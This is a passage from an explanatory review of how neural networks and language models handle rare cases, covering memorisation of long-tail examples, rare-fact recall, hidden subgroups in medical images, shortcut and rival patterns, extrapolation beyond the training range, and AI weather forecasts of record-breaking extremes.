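The stronger evidence comes from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Feldman and Zhang found that 888 of the 10,000 test images depended noticeably on at least one memorised training image of the same class, and 774 of those depended on only one. They then trained new networks without the memorised images that the 888 test images depended on.

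| CIFAR-100 test images | Accuracy with all training images | Accuracy without the influential ones |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| The 888 dependent ones | 72.1% | 45.4% |

The 888 images account for nearly all of the overall loss, so the removed examples had helped with almost nothing else, as the theory predicts for lone examples of rare kinds. The large drop on the 888 images themselves is less informative, since Feldman and Zhang had selected them for their dependence on the removed examples. Some of the pairs are artefacts, however. Those with the strongest influence were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, although more than 80% of the influences were below that level.

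The theory also has support outside image classification. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested it on language tasks, and *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help with new combinations. Anything that limits memorisation, such as compressing a model or training it to protect privacy, will therefore tend to hurt accuracy most on under-represented groups, and an engineer who checks only average accuracy may underestimate the loss.

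### Rare facts in language models

Facts such as birthplaces fit Feldman's assumptions well, because no general pattern predicts where a minor poet was born. A language model has to either memorise the birthplace from a few documents or guess one that is common for similar people.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how accuracy on trivia questions varies with the number of relevant training documents. They counted a document as relevant if it mentions both the question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

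People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that rare questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model of 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many documents but hardly changed on those with few, because the first model had seldom answered those correctly. The document counts are rough, since about 40% of the documents in a manual check contained nothing relevant to the question, but such errors would more likely weaken the trend than create it.

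Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10^18 weights to match people on rare questions. Later models have done much better than this forecast suggested, though on different questions, and their accuracy still depends on how common the topic is. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. Scores rose with model size and with the number of publications on the topic. A fit to 16 of the models explained 60% of the variation. In that fit, making a model ten times larger helped about as much as making the topic more than a thousand times as common.

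The larger models also recalled more obscure work. Among Llama 3.1's correct references, the median paper had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-weight version and 806 for the 405-billion-weight version. The weakest models fell back on common material. When Llama 3.2 1B listed references in political science, eight of the nine were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B cited an author named Smith on all 24 topics. This resembles the crowd in the exemplar formula, though the study did not examine how the models produced these answers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a related finding called knowledge overshadowing, in which popular knowledge suppresses less popular knowledge.

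The largest model with a known size, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million publications, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues use this contrast to argue that averages overstate reliability on rare topics. But they compare only two topics, and finding ten good references among 32 publications is very hard. Across all 24 topics, this model's scores had almost no correlation with topic frequency. For the best models, the problem may now be confined to the rarest topics.

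Even there, the model may have stored the fact but be unable to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage up to the missing answer to check whether it had stored the fact. They then tested recall by asking about the fact without the passage, in two phrasings and in both directions (where a band first played, and which band first played there). The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the least-read and most-read fifths of the pages. Google has since replaced that model with Gemini 4.

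| Gemini 3 Pro | Rarely read pages | Often read pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning first | 63.3% | 84.6% |

So most of this model's failures on rare facts were failures to recall facts it had stored. Letting it reason before answering raised recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall still depends on the conditions in which a model learned a fact. Rewording the question made no significant difference, but reversing its direction did. In terms of interpolation, the model has stored the precedent but doesn't retrieve it when given the question. However, facts on Wikipedia are fairly prominent, so a model may never have stored even rarer facts.

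### Why larger models retain more

A network's training can also erase a rare precedent before anyone asks about it. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, analysed this in a simplified network that learns several tasks at once. They proved that the best network of a given size keeps the features with the highest utility:

utility = frequency of the task × how much the feature reduces the error on that task

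Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the training data and a rare one 5%, and that each task has features worth 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by frequency, the common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's best feature has only 0.05. A network with room for four features will therefore learn nothing about the rare task, however much data it is trained on, while one with room for five will also learn the rare task's best feature.

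Huang and colleagues then trained language models with between 4 million and 4 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with examples of two invented tasks at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. These models also did well on held-out examples, so they had learned more than the individual training examples. The models did worse when the team inserted the same total number of examples in larger batches with longer gaps between them.

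They support the explanation that small models learn from rare examples and then forget them. A rare example shifts the weights a little, and the common text that follows pushes them back before the next rare example arrives. A larger model has already fitted the common text well enough that this text produces only weak updates, so the effect of rare examples can build up. When the team measured these updates in one layer, ordinary text often disturbed the weights for the rare task in a model with 20 million weights, but hardly ever in one with a billion.

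Here too, common cases crowd out rare ones, but during training rather than when the model answers. This also complicates the contrast between memorising and finding a pattern, because a network that retains rare examples for longer has more chance to learn what they have in common. The experiments covered only two artificial tasks and models far smaller than today's best, so they don't show how rare a task can be before current models fail to learn it. Huang and colleagues suggest that including more examples of a rare task may be more efficient than enlarging the model.

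### Hidden subgroups in medical images

Rare kinds of medical case often have no label of their own. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined networks with excellent average results. One of them detected 98.1% of hip fractures on X-rays. A radiologist then sorted the 643 fractures in the test data by type and appearance.

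| Fractures | Number | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 98.1% |
| Pertrochanteric (the most common type) | 319 | 99.7% |
| Cervical | 81 | 91.1% |
| Subtrochanteric | 29 | 95.7% |
| Subtle in appearance (any type) | 38 | 90.0% |

Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but more than half of the dozen or so fractures that the network missed. The network did better on subtrochanteric fractures, which were rarer still, so rarity was not the only cause. Subtle fractures were rare and also hard to see. One would expect these results if common cases outweigh rare ones, but the study did not test how the network reached its answers.

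A second network was used to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air around it. It gave a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it 87% of the time. This figure was 94% for patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 77% for those who did not. The network therefore did worst on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on a diagnosis. Here the network probably used the drain as a shortcut, since 80% of the pneumothorax images showed one and a drain is much easier to see than a collapsed lung.

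Such subgroups are difficult to find when nobody has labelled them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped test images automatically by the network's own representation of them. This worked for pneumothorax, where 17% of the images in the group with the most errors showed a drain, compared with 84% in the group with the fewest. The same method did not separate the subgroups well on X-rays of bones and joints. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore variation irrelevant to the diagnosis, so differences in how a machine took the image may not appear in the representation at all. Hospital records often don't help either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter clinically do not always correspond to the information developers have about each patient.

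## How pattern-based generalisation fails on rare cases

A system that applies a pattern doesn't need a close precedent, so it can handle many rare cases that defeat interpolation. It can still go wrong on rare cases in four ways:

1. It applies the pattern to an exception, as when a child who has learned to add "-ed" says "goed".
2. The pattern is a shortcut, as when a network detects a collapsed lung from the chest drain that treats it.
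3. The training data fit several patterns that give different answers only on rare cases, and the system has learned a wrong one.
4. The pattern is right, but the case lies outside the conditions in which it holds. A dose per kilogram that suits children may be too high for a heavy adult.

### Exceptions and the English past tense

Children learning English often say "came" correctly, then start saying "comed", and later return to "came". Psychologists call the error over-regularisation and the pattern U-shaped, because accuracy falls and then recovers. Marcus, Pinker and colleagues (1992), in *Overregularization in language acquisition*, analysed 11,521 irregular past-tense utterances by 83 children. The error was rare, with a median rate of 2.5% of these forms, according to the abstract on Steven Pinker's website. *More overregularizations after all* (2000) disputes part of this account.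 It reports substantial periods of over-regularisation in three children and argues that overall rates would look low for most children in any case.

*Why do children say "breaked"?* explains the error as a failure of recall. The speaker uses the irregular form if it comes to mind and adds "-ed" if it doesn't. Many adults would say "strived", for instance, because "strove" is rare and hard to retrieve. On this account, the "-ed" pattern is most likely to cause errors on the rarest exceptions.

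Pinker and Prince argued in 1988 that people form the past tense with two mechanisms, a rule for regular verbs and memory for irregular ones. They were replying to Rumelhart and McClelland, who in 1986 had trained a single neural network on both kinds of verb without giving it any rules. By Pinker and Prince's estimate, the network ranked the correct past-tense form highest for only about 67% of verbs. It also made errors that children rarely make, such as "ated".

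In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) tried again with a type of network developed for machine translation. They used 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and compared the network with a program that learns explicit rules. The table gives the accuracy of each on held-out verbs.

| Held-out verbs | Neural network | Rule learner |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 98.9% | 100% |
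| Irregular | 28.6% | 0% |
| All | 95.1% | 94.5% |

The overall scores are almost the same because irregular verbs are only 4% of the total. The network's errors on irregular verbs were all over-regularisations, such as "throwed". No learner can know that an unfamiliar verb is irregular, so this is hardly a defect. Most of the irregular verbs it got right resembled ones from training. It produced "retold" after training on "told", and "slung" after training on similar verbs such as "fling" and "cling". The network apparently applied the rule by default but could extend an exception to very similar verbs.

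Researchers still dispute whether networks learn as children do. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) argues that networks depend too much on frequency and don't relapse into errors where children do. The 1986 network did relapse, but only because its developers trained it on irregular verbs first and then added many regular ones.

Networks can also relapse on exceptions when the mix of training data never changes. In *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, Sabatelli (2026) trained small networks to reproduce a sine wave, except in one stretch where the correct answer was 0.8 above the wave. About 15% of the training points came from this stretch. The networks' answers there rose to an average of 0.65 above the wave, fell back to 0.43, and then climbed towards 0.8. Their error on the rest of the wave kept falling while this happened, so a developer who watched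 only the overall error could have stopped training during the relapse.

The relapse was deeper when exceptions were rarer. It measured about 0.5 when exceptions made up 2.5% of the training points and almost zero at 40%. But one of the four curves Sabatelli tried produced almost no relapse, so rarity isn't the only cause.

Over-regularised words such as "thinked" are weaker evidence of pattern-based generalisation in language models than in children, because a model could be copying them. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) checked 92 irregular verbs and found the over-regularised form of every one in GPT-2's training text. Correct regular forms also don't show whether a model follows a rule or generalises from similar words. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) compared the language model GPT-J with a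 rule-based model and a similarity-based one on turning made-up adjectives into nouns. The two models predicted GPT-J's answers equally well for classes of adjective with a regular pattern, so only the less regular classes could show which was the better match.

### Learning a rule and its exceptions together

A system that must handle both common cases and exceptions has to learn the rule without losing the exceptions. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, worked out mathematically when one learner can do both. Their model has four parts:

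1. Each training case is a list of random numbers.
2. A hidden rule labels most cases +1 or −1. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total.
3. A coin flip labels the remaining fraction ε of cases, which they call facts. Nobody tells the learner which cases these are.
4. After training, the learner gets two scores: how often it follows the rule on new cases, and how often it returns the recorded label of a fact.

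A coin flip agrees with the rule half the time, so if 20% of the cases are facts, about 10% of the labels contradict the rule. The learner cannot tell these labels from clerical errors. They count as facts because the second score penalises the learner for ignoring them.

A linear learner, which can only compute a weighted sum and take its sign, can't do well on both scores. If its weights match the rule exactly, it gets half of the facts wrong. Farné and colleagues therefore studied kernel methods, which predict from a weighted sum of similarities to all the training cases. For their analysis, the similarity can take this form:

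similarity = r · ρ + m · ρ²

Here ρ measures the overlap between two cases. It is 1 when a case is compared with itself and close to 0 for two different cases, so ρ² is practically zero unless the two cases are the same. The part with r carries information from one case to another, which lets the learner learn the rule. The part with m lets it correct its answer to one training case while hardly affecting the others.

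Both scores depend on the balance between r and m, and on how strongly training penalises large weights. With almost no penalty, a learner with any m above zero recalls every fact, but it may follow the rule less well. The main result, for learners that minimise squared error, is that one balance avoids this cost:

m ÷ r = π ÷ (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

The ratio is 0.94 when 10% of the cases are facts, 1.45 at 20% and 5.28 at 50%. At this ratio, the learner recalls every fact and also follows the rule as well as any learner of this type can. If m is smaller, it can follow the rule equally well only with a penalty that makes it forget some facts. If m is larger, it remembers the facts but follows the rule less well. With the hinge loss, another common measure of error, the two goals nearly coincide.

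With 10% facts and about 2.2 training cases for each number in the list, the best learner of this type still broke the rule on 20.8% of new cases, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method. The relative gap widens with more data, because halving the error eventually takes four times as much data for these learners but only twice as much for the best possible method.

Farné and colleagues also tested networks on 6,144 photographs. The networks had to learn a rule for telling cats from dogs and memorise facts, which were random labels given to 1,228 cars. The researchers trained each network, froze its learned features, and refitted only the last step with different penalties. With a four-layer network, the penalty that worked best on new cats and dogs also preserved every car's label. When the features were random and untrained, the network got many of the cars' labels wrong at the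 best penalty for cats and dogs.

That is encouraging, but cars look nothing like cats or dogs, which probably makes them easy to store separately. A healthy patient with marker M, however, looks just like the patients who follow the pattern. The theory and the photograph experiments both measure recall by showing the learner the same training case again, so they don't show whether a network would recognise a new patient with the same kind of exception.

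### Shortcuts and rival patterns

A shortcut can work well on average. In the X-rays studied by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a detector that looked only for chest drains would find four-fifths of the collapsed lungs but miss every one in a patient without a drain.

A system could fit the X-rays of those patients better by using features of the lung itself. Sometimes, though, the correct pattern fits the training data no better than a wrong one. Suppose a system learns the dose of a drug from the records of three children. The correct dose is 10 mg per kilogram of body weight, but a formula based on age fits the records just as well.

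| Child | Age | Weight | Weight rule: 10 mg × weight | Age rule: 20 mg × (age + 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training | 4 | 16 kg | 160 mg | 160 mg |
| In training | 6 | 20 kg | 200 mg | 200 mg |
| In training | 8 | 24 kg | 240 mg | 240 mg |
| New, unusually small | 8 | 16 kg | 160 mg | 240 mg |

The age rule gives the small child 50% too much. A thousand more records of children with the usual weight for their age would not help, because both rules would fit them all. This problem is called underdetermination. The rule the system learns can then depend on its random starting parameters, as in Qin and colleagues' experiments with questions.

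A training task can also leave out distinctions that matter later. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained models to predict the next move in the board game Othello, and nearly all of the models' top choices were legal. When they fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. A model can predict legal moves without telling such boards apart.

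### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences, each showing the planets of one solar system moving around their sun. The model learned to predict the next positions from the earlier ones. On held-out systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

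Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, using ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to other problems:

force = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the transformer had learned this law, it should have been able to learn to report the force from a modest number of examples. The test had four steps:

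1. Fine-tune the model to report the strength of the force, using 9,000 systems with one planet each and two moments from each of 1,000 test systems.
2. Ask it for the force at other moments in the test systems.
3. Run a program that searches for a formula linking the model's answers to the masses and the distance.
4. Repeat the search on five different samples of the answers.

For the model, which predicted orbits almost perfectly, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple interpolation method that used the two nearest neighbours. The same program recovered Newton's law from that method's answers in all five samples.

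These results fit what Freeborn calls fractured understanding, in which a network learns real regularities as fragments that work locally but seldom combines them into one general principle. The results don't prove that the transformer contained no physics, because the test relies on fine-tuning. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that this kind of adaptation can corrupt the physics a model has learned.

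In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to the form of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model started out treating neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols. It never accurately learned how the bins were arranged, which made distances hard to compute. Liu and colleagues instead supplied coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then scored how well a simple linear formula could read the force, or the shape of the ellipse, from the network's internal numbers, with 1 being a perfect score.

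| Positions in context | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the long context represented Kepler's ellipses more accurately than Newton's forces, yet it predicted orbits better than the other network. A developer who chose between the two by how accurately they predicted orbits would have picked the one with the less general pattern. The comparison is easier than the original test because every sun in Liu and colleagues' data had the same mass, so the network could compute the force from the planet's position alone.

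Kepler's ellipses are also a correct pattern with limits. For one planet and one sun, the orbit is an exact ellipse under Newton's law. If another large planet pulls on the first, the path departs from the ellipse, although Newton's law still holds for each pair of bodies. Both groups left the pull between planets out of their simulations, so the training data included no orbits that depart from an ellipse for this reason. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that computes forces could handle radically new situations.

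### Are these failures harder to notice?

When interpolation fails because there is no similar precedent, a tester can measure the large distance to the nearest training case. A wrong pattern can fail even on a case that looks ordinary. The small eight-year-old is two years and 4 kg away from the nearest child in the records, the same distance that separates neighbouring children in the records. In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues chose to test the moments whose masses, positions and velocities most resembled those used for fine-tuning, and the model still got the law wrong.

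Measuring distance catches some of these failures. A measure that accounts for how weight normally rises with age would flag the small child, and almost any measure would flag a 120 kg adult. But distance can't catch an exception caused by something missing from the record, such as an untested gene that blocks the effect of marker M.

A network's confidence is no better as a warning that a case is unfamiliar. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, gave Kirov and Cotterell's type of network made-up verbs, which have no established past tense. The network usually gave more than 98% probability to a single form, such as "nolded" for "nold". Corkery and colleagues think this is probably because training had always presented one correct answer. Comparing several networks would not have revealed the uncertainty either, because ten networks with different starting weights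 mostly agreed on the most likely form and disagreed only about the second most likely.

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) found that both the confidence of groups of neural networks and distance-based measures of uncertainty were misleading in a test with a wave pattern that spreads out from a centre. Using only its training data, a system that had recovered the exact rule could answer 56.3% of the questions about distant points. On those questions, the groups of networks were confidently wrong, and the distance-based measures gave their highest uncertainty ratings even though the exact rule gives the right answers.

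Interpolation can be overconfident too, since the exemplar formula can give an equally confident answer when no stored case resembles the new one. A distance check also misses a misleading close neighbour, just as it can miss a wrong pattern. The claim that pattern failures are harder to notice therefore applies mainly to comparisons with interpolation failures caused by a missing precedent. None of these studies measured both kinds of failure in the same system, so they don't show how large the difference is.

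A test on a child who is small for their age would expose the age rule, but the tester has to think of the rival patterns first. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method. They could test for Newton's law only because they already knew to look for it.

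## What networks predict far outside their training range

When a case lies far outside the training range, no training example determines the answer, so the network's prediction depends on its design and on tendencies it acquired in training. Researchers have found that some networks continue in a straight line, some revert to a constant prediction, and some grow more confident the further the case is from the training data. Which of these happens depends partly on what makes the case unusual.

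### Continuing in a straight line

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit can put one bend in an otherwise straight line, so a network with enough units can follow almost any curve within the training range. Outside that range, there are no data to fit bends to, so the network's predictions tend to continue in a straight line.

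In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the predictions of an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network quickly become linear along any straight line from the origin. In experiments with networks of various depths and widths, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in predictions outside the training range. A ReLU network of finite width has a finite number of bends, so its predictions must eventually become linear, but the new finding was that this happens soon after the inputs leave the training range.

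Suppose an idealised network learns y = x² from examples between x = −2 and x = 2. At x = 2, the curve has a height of 4 and a slope of 4, so the network continues with:

prediction = 4 + 4 × (x − 2)

| x | Correct answer | Nearest-neighbour prediction | Idealised ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 25 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 100 | 4 | 36 |

The nearest-neighbour method repeats the answer from the closest training example. The network does better because it extends a trend, but the trend only holds near x = 2. The error is easy to miss at x = 3, but by x = 10 the prediction is only about a third of the correct answer. A real network's slope would differ somewhat from 4.

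Xu and colleagues' networks failed in this way on squares, cosines and square roots. They did well when the correct pattern was linear and the training data covered all directions. A minimal network for y = 2x shows why coverage matters. It needs one unit that is active when x is positive and another that is active when x is negative. If every training case has a positive x, the second unit is always off, so training never adjusts its weight. The prediction for x = −5 then depends on that weight's random starting value.

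Gaps in the training data are harder to see when there are more input features. Xu and colleagues found much larger errors when one feature had the same value in all the training data, or when some features were always negative. They connect this with shortcuts, as when every camel in a photo collection stands in a desert. The data then contain no camels on other backgrounds, and the network may extrapolate wrongly to a camel on grass.

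### Building the curve into the network

A designer who knows what kind of curve to expect can supply it. The simplest fix in the example is to give the network x² as an input. The correct pattern is then a straight line in that input, which the network can extend to 100.

Xu and colleagues tested this idea on graph neural networks, which process points joined by links, such as towns joined by roads. Each point repeatedly updates its own numbers using those of its neighbours. To find the shortest route from a starting town, the correct update is:

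distance to a town = the smallest value of (distance to a neighbouring town + length of the road from there)

If a town has one neighbour that is 30 km from the start and 25 km away by road, and another that is 50 km from the start and 10 km away, the routes through them are 55 km and 60 km long, so the shortest is 55 km. Most graph networks add up the values they receive from the neighbours. The learned part of the network then has to approximate the minimum, which isn't linear, and it fails on unfamiliar maps. When Xu and colleagues built the minimum into the network, the learned part only had to add two numbers, which is a linear task, and the network performed much better on larger maps, new layouts and longer roads.

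They also trained graph networks to predict how bodies move under gravity. Given masses and positions, the networks extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances. Their predictions improved when the researchers also supplied each body's mass divided by the square of its distance, with the direction of the pull. The networks could in principle have computed this from the original inputs, but supplying it gave them most of Newton's law and left only a linear step to learn.

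The built-in curve has to match the task closely. Units that square their input let a two-layer network extend x² correctly, but a four-layer network failed because repeated squaring produces higher powers such as x⁴. The training data also matter. A network with a built-in maximum was worse at finding the largest number of links at any point in a graph if every point in its training graphs had the same number of links.

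In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the built-in structure helped much less within the training range, where an ordinary network can approximate the curve. On held-out cases from the training distribution, a network that extrapolates well would therefore score about the same as one that doesn't.

### Falling back on a constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different tendency in image and text networks. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions often drifted towards the best constant guess, which is the single answer that would give the lowest average training error if the network ignored its input. For a network that predicts a number and minimises squared error, this is the average of the training answers. For a classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data, or 10% each for ten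 equally common classes.

The team tested this on eight datasets. They blurred photographs or added noise, replaced photographs with sketches and paintings, and used skin images from a different country. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's predictions generally came to the constant guess. The text result is weaker evidence than the others, because the team kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, and predictions on those may well be less confident anyway.

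The explanation has three steps:

1. Training tunes each layer to respond strongly to the kinds of signal that familiar inputs produce.
2. An unfamiliar input produces signals that match this tuning less well, so the later layers pass on less of them. If each layer passed on 60% as much as it does for a familiar input, only 8% would remain after five layers.
3. The output then comes mostly from the biases, which are constants that each layer adds whatever the input is.

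Kang and colleagues measured the shrinking signal directly. They also calculated what the networks would output if one of the last layers received a signal of zero, and found that this output was close to the best constant guess.

Predictions did not always move towards the constant guess. When Kang and colleagues altered images of digits to fool the network, the internal signal became stronger and the predictions moved away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted towards the constant on blurred faces, but predicted higher ages on faces with added specks of noise. The researchers suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, a shortcut that would have kept the signal strong on images very unlike the training data.

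Drifting towards the constant guess is cautious when the classes are about equally common. But if 99% of the patients in a training set are healthy, the best constant guess is a 99% probability of "healthy", and a network that fell back on it would confidently classify a very unusual patient as healthy.

The constant guess also depends on what the network learns to predict. Kang and colleagues trained some networks to predict the reward for each action. Naming the right class scored 1 point, naming a wrong one scored −4, and declining to answer scored 0. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class scores an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points, so the best constant choice is to decline. These networks declined more often as the images became stranger. Ordinary classifiers did about as well on familiar images but kept answering on strange ones, where they scored much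 lower.

### Growing more confident with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a seemingly opposite result in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Under a very mild condition, multiplying all the numbers in almost any input by an ever larger factor drives a ReLU classifier's confidence in some class towards 100%.

A classifier computes a score for each class and turns the differences between the scores into probabilities. Far from the training data, each score changes linearly with distance, almost always at a different rate for each class. Suppose the gap between two classes' scores grows by 1 for each unit of distance. The favoured class has a probability of 73% when the gap is 1, 99.3% when it is 5 and 99.995% when it is 10. This confidence comes entirely from extending the linear trends, because there are no training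 data at those distances.

Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks avoid the problem. These classifiers score each class by a weighted sum of similarities to the training cases. For an input far from every training case, all the scores are close to zero, so the classes get nearly the same probability. The exemplar formula doesn't have this property because it divides by the total similarity. In the earlier example of two patients at distances 10 and 12, it gave disease A a probability of 88%. A radial basis function network with the same two similarities as its scores would give almost exactly 50%.

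Kang's and Hein's results are compatible because they concern different ways of being far from the data. Hein and colleagues keep the direction of the input fixed and increase its size without limit, which eventually makes the signal so strong that the biases are negligible. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the kind of image, which weakened the signal until the biases dominated. If only 8% of the signal remains, restoring it would require an input about 13 times as large, but the maximum brightness of pixels prevents such an increase in an image. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their theorem does not directly apply to images.

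A network given a strange photograph is therefore more likely to drift towards the constant guess, while a laboratory value far above any on record could make a ReLU network falsely confident. Neither outcome is guaranteed in practice, because Kang's result is a tendency with known exceptions and Hein's theorem doesn't establish how far an input must be from the training data before confidence becomes extreme.

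### Storms stronger than any in training

Weather forecasting tests this on a much larger scale. Physics-based models solve equations of atmospheric motion that apply to record temperatures as much as to ordinary ones. AI weather models learn from past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that combines observations with a physics-based model. The theorems above don't cover networks this complex, so only experiments can show how they behave outside their training range.

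Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained several copies of the AI model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. One copy had all the data. For the others, they removed tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-point hurricane scale, from either the whole world, the North Atlantic only or the western Pacific only. They then tested every copy on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

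All the copies forecast global weather about equally well. But the copy trained without any strong cyclones could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms, so it had not learned from weaker storms how the strongest ones behave. The copies trained without the strong storms of a single ocean basin did better. Sun and colleagues see this as an encouraging sign that a model can apply what it learned about strong storms in one region to storms in another.

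The model therefore needed strong storms in its training data, but they didn't have to come from the same region. It could be interpolating, if it treats a strong storm in the Pacific as similar to one in the Atlantic. It could also have learned a general pattern that can be learned only from strong storms. The test was severe because the strongest storms left in the training data were Category 2. A model in normal use has been trained on many strong storms, and has to extrapolate this far only for a storm much stronger than all of them.

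This helps to explain why AI models forecast hurricanes so well. The US National Hurricane Center has used them since June 2025, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), Michael Lowry reports that through 6 September of the 2026 season, Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and matched them on storm strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two models in operational use outperformed the leading physics-based system by a larger margin near cyclones than for global weather as a whole.

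These results mostly concern storms with many precedents, and a season's average can hide errors on the unusual ones. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) tested Huawei's Pangu-Weather on storms from 2020 to 2024. It predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall, but not the rare tracks with a sudden turn, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. Khanun was rare for its path, so a check on storm strength alone would not have flagged it. Pangu-Weather is several years old, and newer models may handle such turns better.

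### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for events outside the range of the training data. They divided the world's land into small grid cells and found each cell's highest and lowest values for each calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Values beyond these counted as records, and ERA5 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. Many of these records belong to the same event, such as the Siberian heatwave early that year.

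Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models generally had smaller errors over all weather, but HRES did better on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is). The AI models forecast too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models essentially interpolate between past weather patterns and have a structural problem with extrapolation.

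Two later studies dispute this conclusion. Part of their argument is that the three AI models learn to minimise squared error, and the forecast that minimises it is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the local record is 40 °C, and temperatures of 38, 40 and 42 °C are equally likely tomorrow. The best forecast is then 40 °C. If 42 °C occurs, a tester who examines only record days finds a forecast 2 °C too low, even though the forecaster knew the probabilities exactly. The error will tend to be larger on days that break the record by more. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that errors which grow with the margin therefore do not prove a cap.

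But this doesn't explain why HRES did better. HRES is a single simulation, so it might give 38, 40 or 42 °C. If it gave these values at random, it would also be 2 °C too low on average when 42 °C occurred. Its smaller errors must come from something else, such as real skill, a tendency to forecast extremes too often, or the way the testers measured error.

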